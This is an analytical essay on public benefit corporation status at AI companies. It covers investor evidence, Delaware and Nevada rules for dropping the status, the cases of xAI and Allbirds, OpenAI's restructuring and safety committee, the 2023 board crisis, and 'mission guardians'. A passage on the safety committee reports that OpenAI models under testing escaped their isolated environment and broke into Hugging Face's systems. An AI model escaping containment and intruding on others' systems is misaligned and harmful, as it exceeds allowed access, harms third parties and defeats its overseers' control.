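Good companies were also scarce. American venture investment grew from $8.1 billion in 1995 to nearly $100 billion in 2018, while average returns fell from over 88% a year in the late 1990s to 14.9% in the five years to 2017. An investor competing for one of the few great start-ups might accept an odd legal form, just as it accepts a smaller stake or weaker control rights. And many public benefits are cheap. In 2015 a company could offset a ton of carbon emissions for $3.30 on average. Warby Parker, which was not yet a PBC, gave away a less expensive pair of glasses for every pair it sold.

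Dorff and colleagues concluded that PBC status was a "secondary" factor for investors, who would tolerate a wider purpose as long as they could see a profit. Two results made them wonder about purpose washing. The average investment was much higher in PBCs that sell to consumers, who might pay more for a good cause, and PBCs raised smaller rounds than ordinary companies. Their data could not show whether any company was purpose washing. Chen and Mezzanotti later found that PBCs are also overrepresented among firms that sell to businesses, which weakens the idea that companies adopt the label mainly to appeal to consumers.

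Scholars who study the form's legal terms also think it demands little. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon (2020) find that, apart from the required social purpose, it differs little from an ordinary corporation. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) argues that the statute's default rules for public benefit corporations "undermine their commitment value". The status poses little risk to investors unless a company's charter is stricter than those defaults.

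The difference between the two explanations matters if an AI company wants to delay a dangerous model by six months. Investors who value the mission might accept the delay, but those who thought the status was harmless never agreed to lose money this way and might resist once they saw the cost. We can't tell from the funding data how many investors are in each group, because few of these companies have probably faced a choice in which the public benefit would cost investors so much.

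### How little of the data concerns AI

Among venture-backed start-ups, 31.5% of PBCs are in information technology, against 48.6% of ordinary companies. Only some of those 236 PBCs work on AI, and very few can be training models as powerful as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Another 28% of PBCs are in consumer products and services. The figures on deal size and exits stop in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the only Anthropic financing they could include is its first large round.

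The difference matters because an investor in a shoe company can estimate what its public benefit will cost. Recycled materials add a certain amount to the cost of each pair, and the company can raise prices or cut back if sales are poor. At Anthropic, the cost would depend on what safety tests found in a model that didn't exist when the investor bought the stock, so it could be nothing for years and then $2 billion in six weeks.

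Neither study measures how boards make decisions. Funding, deal size and exits are results that investors care about, and a PBC could do well on all of them without its directors ever discussing the public benefit. The closest thing to evidence about conduct comes from Chen and Mezzanotti, who find that PBCs are more likely to file patents for environmental technology but no more likely to file patents in general. They think this may mean that PBCs operate differently. It may also mean that people who want to develop environmental technology tend to choose the PBC form. Chen and Mezzanotti leave open whether PBCs deliver on their promises.

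The study raises one more doubt about applying its results to listed companies. Venture investors watch their companies closely, and the form may work partly because they do. Anthropic now has a great many stockholders who will never speak to a director. (Chen and Mezzanotti also cite research on Nevada, where public companies invested less and had weaker governance after the state loosened the duty to stockholders.)

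### Looking for a discount in the price

The amount a PBC raises doesn't show whether investors paid less for its stock because they expected it to give up profits. Suppose two start-ups each raise $20 million. Investors in the ordinary corporation accept 25% of its stock, which values the company at $80 million. Investors in the PBC insist on 30%, which values it at about $67 million, or about 17% less.

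Chen and Mezzanotti have data on the share of each company that investors bought, which averaged 26%, but their main results don't compare that share between PBCs and other companies. Dorff and colleagues compared only the size of rounds. A proper test would need both the share bought and the size of the round for companies of similar quality, and quality is hard to measure in a start-up.

The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI certainly show no sign that investors shun PBCs. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives the figures for 2025, and Chen and Mezzanotti those for mid-2026. The figure for the listing is an estimate from just before it, in a New York Times article that appeared in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). (The outstanding shares alone,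 at the offer price of $83, were worth about $1.1 trillion.)

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | – |
| October 2025 | – | $500 billion |
| November 2025 | About $350 billion | – |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | $840 billion |
| November 2026 | More than $1.4 trillion (expected at the listing) | Not listed |

Anthropic's value rose more than fivefold in nine months while it was a PBC. When it listed, it raised a record $81.3 billion in the public offering and another $26 billion in a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The prospectus disclosed the PBC structure to buyers.

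These numbers could still include a small discount for PBC status. At a valuation of $965 billion, a 1% discount would have cost the company's owners almost $10 billion, about five times the revenue lost in the hypothetical six-week delay. Nobody could detect a discount that small in a valuation that had nearly doubled between September and November of the year before. To measure it, we would need to compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that wasn't a PBC. OpenAI doesn't fit because it is also a PBC, and its earlier structure capped investors' profits. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, but they earn most of their money from advertising.

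Stockholder votes are clearer evidence of what investors think. In 2021, 99% of the software firm Veeva's stockholders approved its conversion to a PBC, ImpactAlpha reported. Veeva was already publicly traded, so investors who expected the status to hurt the share price had reason to vote no. Its general counsel said the company had not seen the change as a trade-off with financial performance. This again suggests that investors think the status costs them little, at least at a company that sells software to drug makers. Chen and Mezzanotti add that none of the venture-backed PBCs that went public had converted back before or around its listing.

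The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which has reportedly advised Anthropic since 2022 and worked on its listing, is more cautious, warning start-ups that PBC status is "not always a good fit" for venture capital. Boston 25 News reports that stockholders generally don't prefer the arrangement because it gives the board more power. Neither source quantifies the effect, and a general dislike of the form might not apply to a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

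Conversations before the listing suggest that this is roughly what happened. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers who wanted to understand the business. He told The New York Times that few asked about the company's governance, even though he believed it would choose safety over money and thought this might put off some investors. Paul Abrahimzadeh, of the investment firm 1789 Capital, thought investors could find the structure hard to understand but would inevitably be enthusiastic. "You have to own it," he said. "The question is at what price?"

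If a discount does appear in Anthropic's share price, it will be hard to attribute to PBC status, because the price will also reflect the founders' control and a trust that elects directors. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, told The New York Times that it would "wait and see" how the company's structure worked out. Its complaint was about the founders' voting power, which it has long opposed at companies of every legal form.

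## How a company can drop the status

Investors who come to dislike a company's public benefit may be able to remove it. A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by deleting the benefit from its charter, which Delaware now treats like most other charter changes. The directors propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting power approve it, but the people the benefit is supposed to help have no vote.

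### How Delaware lowered the vote

A Delaware public benefit corporation can now drop the status by an ordinary majority vote, but leaving used to be harder. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, which created the form in 2013, set separate votes for joining and leaving, and its 90% requirement applied only to joining. *SB75* changed both votes in 2015, and *House Bill No. 341* repealed the special voting requirements in 2020.

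| In force from | To become a PBC | To stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of each class of shares, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not |
| August 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock |
| July 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock |

In 2015 the legislature kept the two-thirds vote required for an exit but stopped counting each class of shares separately, which made the vote much easier to win. Suppose a company has 60 common and 40 preferred shares with one vote each, and a foundation that cares about the mission owns 14 of the preferred. Under the 2013 rule, the foundation could block an exit alone, because the other 26 preferred shares were just short of two-thirds of their class. From 2015 it would have needed 34 shares to block one, and since 2020, when the threshold fell to a majority,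 it would need 50.

Delaware made these changes mainly to get more companies to adopt the status. Wilson Sonsini's *2020 Delaware Statutory Amendments Reduce Barriers to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the state's bar association proposed the 2020 amendments. At that point the firm knew of no Delaware company that had converted while publicly traded. Another barrier was the appraisal right, which let stockholders who opposed a conversion ask a court to value their shares and make the company pay them that amount in cash. A note on JD Supra suggests that this right may have deterred some conversions. The legislature removed it for most listed companies in 2015 and for the rest in 2020. Stockholders who had bought shares for the mission and opposed dropping the status never had an equivalent right.

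The official summary of the 2020 act mentions the lower vote required to drop PBC status but gives no reason for it. Lawmakers may have wanted PBCs to follow the same voting rules as other corporations. An easier exit may also make founders more willing to adopt the status.

Listed companies started converting to PBCs after 2020. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) counts 15 public PBCs by January 2022, including Veeva and the drug maker United Therapeutics, both of which converted after listing. It's hard to attribute these conversions to the lower voting threshold, since Veeva's 99% approval would probably have met the old two-thirds requirement too.

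### A higher bar in the charter

A company can make leaving harder than the law does. Section 102(b)(4) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter require a larger vote of all the stock, of one class or of the directors. Stockholders can't get around this by first deleting the higher requirement with a bare majority, because section 242(b)(4) makes them meet the higher requirement to change it. A charter could demand 90% for an exit, or give a charity a special class of stock and require its consent. (OpenAI has accepted its own limits on changing its charter.)

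A higher voting threshold protects the status only if people outside the controlling group hold enough votes to block its removal. Who holds the votes can therefore matter more than the fraction required. At Anthropic, the votes are concentrated in a company owned by the co-founders.

A PBC can also keep the status but change the public benefit stated in its charter. Before 2020 this required a two-thirds stockholder vote. It now requires a majority, unless the charter says otherwise.

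### Leaving through a sale

A merger can end the status without a separate vote on the public benefit, because a PBC that merges into an ordinary corporation loses the charter that gives it the status. Between 2013 and 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote when the PBC's stockholders would receive stock in a company that lacked the same public benefit. The requirement did not cover sales for cash, so a cash buyer could already avoid it. A majority vote is now the default for both stock and cash deals.

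The buyer might instead keep the PBC as a subsidiary. The subsidiary would keep its charter, and its directors would still have to balance the three interests. But the buyer would be the only stockholder, so it could replace the directors and then sign a consent form to approve deleting the benefit. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo say a stockholder of the parent might be able to sue on the subsidiary's behalf, though they think the courts' test may make such a suit largely impracticable.

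### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its benefit corporation status in Nevada, where the requirements for doing so are stricter than Delaware's. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, holders of two-thirds of every class and series of shares must approve the change, including shares that normally carry no vote. The same vote is required for a merger that would end the status, and for a sale of nearly all the company's property outside its usual course of business.

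According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation in April. The status got press attention only after xAI began rolling out its chatbot, Grok, that November. Gizmodo, citing a report by The Information, quoted the purpose in xAI's filing: a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This phrase, which does not refer to AI, comes from Nevada's definition of the general public benefit that every benefit corporation there must pursue.

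xAI could assess its own compliance against an outside standard, although The Decoder reported that Nevada would require an outsider to do it every year. The Decoder also reported that xAI planned to raise at least $1 billion, so the company evidently didn't think the status would prevent it from raising money.

In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again, ending its benefit corporation status. It made no announcement and gave no public reason. When it sued OpenAI that November, it still described itself to the court as a "Nevada benefit corporation", and it did so again in May 2025. That month Fortune (2025) also listed xAI among the AI companies with the status. CNBC first reported the change in August 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026.

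#### What xAI reported

A Nevada benefit corporation's yearly benefit report is normally due within 120 days of the end of its financial year. If xAI's financial year matched the calendar year, its first report was due around April 29, 2024, just before it dropped the status. If its financial year ended later, xAI may have dropped the status before any report was due.

The Future of Life Institute's account of xAI cites the reporting rule but no report that xAI made under it. xAI may have written one, but a report that outsiders can't find would not have shown them whether Grok was having a positive impact on society.

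#### Whether anyone could have objected

Stockholders with slightly more than a third of any class or series could have blocked xAI from dropping the status, but none are known to have tried. xAI was private, and its investors had backed a company led by Musk, so they had little reason to fight him over a general promise to society.

While xAI had the status, its directors and larger stockholders could have sued over a missing report or a failure to pursue the benefit. Suing over the exit itself would have been harder, because the law expressly allows a company to leave if it wins the vote. Nevada defines a benefit corporation as one that has not ended its status, so xAI could also have argued that after May 2024 no one could sue, even over what it did while it had the status. People outside the company never had a right to object.

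If xAI had kept its benefit corporation status until 2026, a deal with SpaceX that ended the status would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of shareholders. Dropping the status in 2024 removed that requirement, though there is no evidence that xAI was considering a merger at the time.

### Allbirds becomes an AI company

The shoe company Allbirds publicly dropped its public benefit corporation status. Once worth $4 billion, it agreed in the spring of 2026 to sell its shoe business for $39 million, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later, it announced that it would use $50 million in new financing to move into AI computing infrastructure. Its stock rose by more than 700%. In the same announcement, Fortune reported, the company asked stockholders to remove environmental conservation from its charter as a public benefit.

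Allbirds' *Proxy Statement* (2026), which explained the proposals to stockholders, says the reason for dropping the status was that the sale agreement barred the company from competing in shoes and its new business would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation". By then the company had bought servers with Nvidia chips and leased them to a customer for about $2.75 million over three years.

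Allbirds needed two-thirds of all the votes to delete the public benefit from its charter, more than Delaware's default, but only a majority to sell the shoe business through which it had pursued that benefit. Nevada law would have required approval by two-thirds of every class for both, assuming the sale covered nearly all of the company's property.

The higher requirement made no practical difference. Allbirds had about 2.5 million Class B shares with ten votes each and 6.2 million Class A shares with one vote each, so Class B holders had 80% of the votes, enough to approve the change alone. Shareholders approved it in June by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). Later that month, the company removed its PBC designation and renamed itself Smartbird, Asianet Newsable reported.

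Allbirds, which had raised venture money before it listed in 2021, shows that a venture-backed PBC can drop the status after going public. It is weaker evidence of how investors view the status. The shoe business was failing and the stock had jumped on the news about AI, so few stockholders would have risked the new plan to keep a clause about conservation.

### What an easy exit does to the commitment

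A public benefit corporation can drop its status with only its directors' agreement and a majority vote of its stockholders. This weakens the constraint, because stockholders are the people whose financial interests the board may sometimes have to set aside, and they can vote to remove the status if they decide that the public benefit costs too much.

The directors' role gives the status some protection, because stockholders of a Delaware corporation can't amend the charter on their own. If the board refuses to propose the change, stockholders have to elect new directors first. A PBC's directors must also apply the balancing requirement when they consider dropping the status, so they should weigh how that would affect the public benefit. But if they are informed and disinterested, a court would probably accept their decision.

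Dropping the status is also a slow way to force the release of a particular model. Allbirds took seven weeks from its announcement to the vote, with no real opposition. On that schedule, a six-week delay of a dangerous model would end before stockholders could vote. The threat matters more to a board that expects to delay models repeatedly, because its investors would have time to organize.

A public vote can also arguably harm a company that is sure to win it. Wilson Sonsini explains that a private company can often collect written consents and notify the remaining stockholders afterwards. A listed company usually has to file its proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission, explain it to stockholders and hold a meeting. At an AI company known for its safety mission, that process would give journalists a story and might lead researchers to quit or customers to ask what had changed.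 Anthropic has been subject to this process since it listed in November 2026, while OpenAI, which is still private, might be able to avoid a meeting.

Neither company that has dropped the status so far is a good test of this argument. xAI suffered no visible harm because hardly anyone knew it had dropped the status, and Allbirds had little reputation left to lose. The harm would be greatest at a successful company whose staff had joined for the mission, and no such company is known to have tried.

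The burden of a public vote protects a company's mission only if the company needs a vote to abandon it. Allbirds needed one because renting out AI servers plainly didn't fit a charter about conservation. The purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI are so broad that either board could release models faster and spend less on safety without asking stockholders to amend the charter.

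## OpenAI: a nonprofit parent and agreements with two attorneys general

Under OpenAI's charter, directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety or security, a restriction that Delaware's PBC law doesn't require. OpenAI accepted this rule in October 2025 so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would not oppose its restructuring. They had this leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a charitable purpose. A company that starts out as a PBC, as Anthropic did, doesn't need an official's consent to write or change its charter.

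A nonprofit has no stockholders who could sue its board for neglecting its purpose, so the law leaves much of the enforcement to the state. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable property held in that state.

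### The capped-profit company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors soon realized that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it at the start and up to $13 billion in all.

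The subsidiary capped what investors and staff could earn, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. The directors appear to have had no obligation except to the mission. Every investor was warned that it would be wise to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation".

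On paper, this structure was stricter than PBC status because the directors didn't have to balance the mission against anything else. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee and legal advocates, describes the structure as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose. Events in November 2023 tested how much control it gave the directors in practice.

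### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members. Altman was the chief executive, Brockman the chair and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo came from outside the company. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Fortune (2023) reports that Brockman had not known about the meeting. He quit after the four removed him from the board too.

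At a trial in 2026, Toner testified that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley said they weren't confident that they knew enough to make informed decisions, which worried them more because the stakes were about to rise (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for around a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The directors' main complaint in this testimony was that they couldn't oversee the company, though press reports from 2023 also describe a fear that Altman was bringing products to market too fast.

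No investor had the votes to stop the board from dismissing Altman. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, heard about the dismissal a few minutes before it became public. It said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and privately pressed the board to take Altman back. Thrive Capital and other venture investors also campaigned for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

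On Sunday the board chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. On Wednesday the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the new board.

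The staff's threat to leave probably mattered more than the investors' complaints, because their departure would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no employees. Many employees held equity that would have lost most of its value if the company collapsed, though they may have had other motives too. Microsoft made the threat believable by offering the staff jobs.

### From a capped profit to a PBC

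The nonprofit still controlled the business after the crisis, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The business would become a PBC without a profit cap, and the nonprofit would hold a large minority stake and fund work in health care, education and science. Some investors wanted the cap removed, and Fried and Reiter name one of them as SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that had made new funding conditional on its removal.

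OpenAI dropped part of this plan in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general. It would still remove the cap, but the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) rejected the legal arguments in a petition against its plans and said it was obeying the law. Not For Private Gain had warned a few days earlier that even the new plan would not, by default, create an enforceable obligation to put the mission first, since a PBC's directors need only balance it against other interests. Over the next few months, the attorneys general negotiated conditions that went further.

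OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this applies "after 15 years". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) interprets this as within 15 years, and warns that the warrant could bias the Foundation towards releasing models quickly. The bias would be weaker if only the price at the end of the period counts, but under either reading the Foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company, now gains when its stock rises.

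#### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation appoints every director of the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, and can remove any of them. Other stockholders can also remove directors, but they need two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation doesn't hold, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to ownership, Microsoft has more than a third of those votes and could block such a removal on its own. The Foundation could also replace a removed director with someone who holds the same views.

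This control depends on the Foundation's directors being willing to use it, and nearly all of them also sit on the PBC's board. At first the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If the Foundation's directors voted to replace the PBC's board, most of them would be voting to remove themselves. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for details on how it would keep the Foundation independent.

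New bylaws also changed the vote needed to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal used to require a simple majority of the nonprofit's board and now requires two-thirds of the PBC directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. The change protects Altman from being dismissed by a narrowly divided board. It would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, which all three outside directors supported.

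### Whether stockholders' money counts

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's charter to have the PBC's directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security issues. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same condition in almost the same words.

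This seems to conflict with section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which requires the directors of every PBC to balance three interests. The charter addresses this by stating that the board considers only the mission after "having considered the appropriate balance" of those interests. In effect, OpenAI has done the balancing in advance for a category of decisions. The charter adds that directors who follow the rule have met their fiduciary duties and are not liable for doing so. No court has yet ruled on whether a charter can settle the balance this way.

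Suppose OpenAI has the power-grid model, and delaying it would cost $2 billion. Another PBC's directors could consider that cost and release the model, but OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to consider the stockholders' loss. If they delay the model, a stockholder therefore can't complain that they ignored the cost.

A determined director could still bring financial concerns back into the discussion. OpenAI has long argued that it needs investors' capital to pursue its mission. The director could say that losing $2 billion would let a less careful competitor get ahead, which would be bad for humanity. The rule probably allows this argument because it is about the mission. The minutes might then look much like those of any other board that wanted to release the model.

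The other uncertainty is which decisions the rule covers. Both agreements include everything the Foundation's safety committee decides, but neither fully defines "safety and security issues". The rule clearly covers releasing the power-grid model. It is less clear whether it covers cutting the budget of the team that would have discovered the danger. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict. On anything outside safety and security, OpenAI's directors have the same wide discretion as those of any other PBC.

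### What the safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend the board's meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

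For the power-grid model, the committee is a much more practical constraint than the balancing requirement, because it doesn't need to own stock, persuade a judge or wait until the model is in use. Its members may consider only the mission when they decide.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had used this power. He said it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said he had met no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or at what cost, and some of the delays may have happened before OpenAI became a PBC.

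The agreement is less explicit about models that OpenAI has not released. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Halting a release would not have prevented this. The committee's authority to require safeguards during development might have, if its members had known about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish what it had known beforehand. (OpenAI also paused some of its training later that summer.)

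The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. The PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public sign by September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

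### Who checks compliance

The two attorneys general monitor the agreements. Under the California agreement, senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware's PBC law requires only a report to stockholders every two years.

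If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the attorney general can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, and it gives no rights to anyone else, so outsiders harmed by a breach could not sue under it. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will always have the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the conditions. They cite the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who notes that the state offices responsible for nonprofits are too busy and understaffed to police them properly.

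Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, because Kolter had described using it. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the rule about considering only the mission, because of the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. That second rating is hard to confirm or refute, because a safety failure doesn't show that directors were thinking about money, and they may never have discussed the tests.

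That month, OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report or named a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had promised to do both by late October. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies.

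### How the terms can change

The conditions are spread across the PBC's charter, a contract between the PBC and the Foundation, and the agreements with the two states, so some are easier to change than others.

| Change | Whose consent OpenAI needs | What the attorneys general receive |
|---|---|---|
| A new mission for the PBC | The PBC's board and stockholders, and the Foundation | 21 days' notice |
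| Removing the charter rule on considering only the mission | The PBC's board and stockholders, and the Foundation | Notice to Delaware of significant governance changes; not on California's 21-day list |
| Less authority for the safety committee | The Foundation's board | Advance notice |
| A material change to the contract on the committee's approval right | The PBC and the Foundation | For California, a copy "promptly" |
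| The Foundation giving up its Class N shares | The Foundation's board | 21 days' notice if this is a change of control |
| Ending the California agreement | The Foundation and California's attorney general, in writing | A veto for California |

Notice gives an attorney general time to object or go to court, but not a veto. When the notice period is 21 days, California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He could also argue that removing the rule on considering only the mission would breach the agreement, because that rule is among the terms OpenAI accepted.

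Nearly every row in the table involves the Foundation's consent, so how well the terms hold depends on its board. Its directors could approve a change as members of the PBC's board and then approve it again as members of the Foundation's. They would owe a different duty in the second vote, and the agreement requires yearly training on that duty. An attorney general who thought they had approved a change to benefit investors could challenge them for breaching their duty to the charity.

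A stock-market listing could test these protections. OpenAI reportedly plans one for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will remain in force afterward. The Foundation can block new classes of voting stock that would weaken its right to choose directors, with some exceptions, such as stock the PBC issues to buy another company.

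### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaking the agreement on which they had founded the nonprofit. He dropped that case in June and brought a similar one in August, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. His lawyers tried to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission and hidden important decisions from its board. OpenAI answered that he was trying to damage a competitor. The jury found against Musk in May.

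His lawyers used the 2023 crisis to argue that the nonprofit's board could no longer control Altman. Schizer testified as an expert that a nonprofit's board should oversee the staff on behalf of the mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it, Piedmont Exedra reports. That standard comes from nonprofit law and does not include stockholders' financial interests, which every PBC must balance against other interests.

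Musk's defeat is therefore almost no evidence of whether OpenAI's directors have met the balancing requirement, and a win would not have shown that PBC status constrains a board. He sued as a founder who felt betrayed, but only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over balancing. Most of the events he complained about also happened before October 2025, and OpenAI had no balancing requirement until then. The trial was more useful for its evidence, which included Kolter's account of the delays and Schizer's analysis of the bylaws.

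### Whether guardians do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Most critics expect guardians to give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can replace them and nobody can design a bonus that rewards benefiting humanity.

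Unilever, a consumer-goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. The board looked after the social mission and the brand, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. Then, in July 2021, the board decided over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of its Israeli partner, who also sold the ice cream in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders.

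At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in both countries. In 2022 Unilever settled with the partner by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream there. The guardians had hurt their investor and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Unilever later moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, which used a new term limit to force out the board's chair.

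This precedent is weaker than Fried and Reiter suggest. They note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week, and the headline of the article they cite blames rising commodity prices. The guardians had also had some success. By their own account, their objections had stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

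The opposite worry is that guardians will do too little. Tallarita wrote in 2023 that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on "amoral drift" concludes that a shift towards profit may be inevitable once essential staff and suppliers hold large stakes. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. According to Courthouse News, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two of its safety teams.

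#### What the 2023 crisis supports

The best evidence for Fried and Reiter's view is one director's statement that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Directors who answered to investors would have been very unlikely to say that. Altman's dismissal also backfired, because he stayed, most of the directors lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies.

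But the directors may not have been sacrificing profit for the mission. They testified mainly that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and any board can dismiss a chief executive for that. Fried and Reiter admit that the directors' motives are uncertain. They also write that the directors almost wiped out the investors, but that loss depended on a mass resignation that never happened, and OpenAI was worth $500 billion two years later.

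The view that guardians do too little doesn't fit the start of the crisis, when four directors defied Microsoft, the venture funds and most of the staff, but it fits the end much better. Tallarita and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggest that money and equity-holding staff can defeat a mission, and in November 2023 those forces defeated a board with full legal control in five days. Both works appeared after the crisis, so they did not predict it. Even so, the crisis on the whole supports this view more strongly, because the guardians failed to carry out their one major decision.

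The directors had the legal power to dismiss anyone, but in practice they could not make 700 employees stay. The safety committee can now take the less drastic step of delaying a single model. Employees are less likely to quit over a six-month delay than over the loss of a popular chief executive. Kolter's account of two delays without pushback is consistent with this, though a longer or more expensive delay might meet more resistance.

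Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current guardians will harm investors soon. Competitors have caught up, so holding back one company's model would do less good, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. The Foundation also has more to give away when the company prospers. Fried and Reiter expect the danger to grow over the decades, as people nobody can now predict replace the current guardians.

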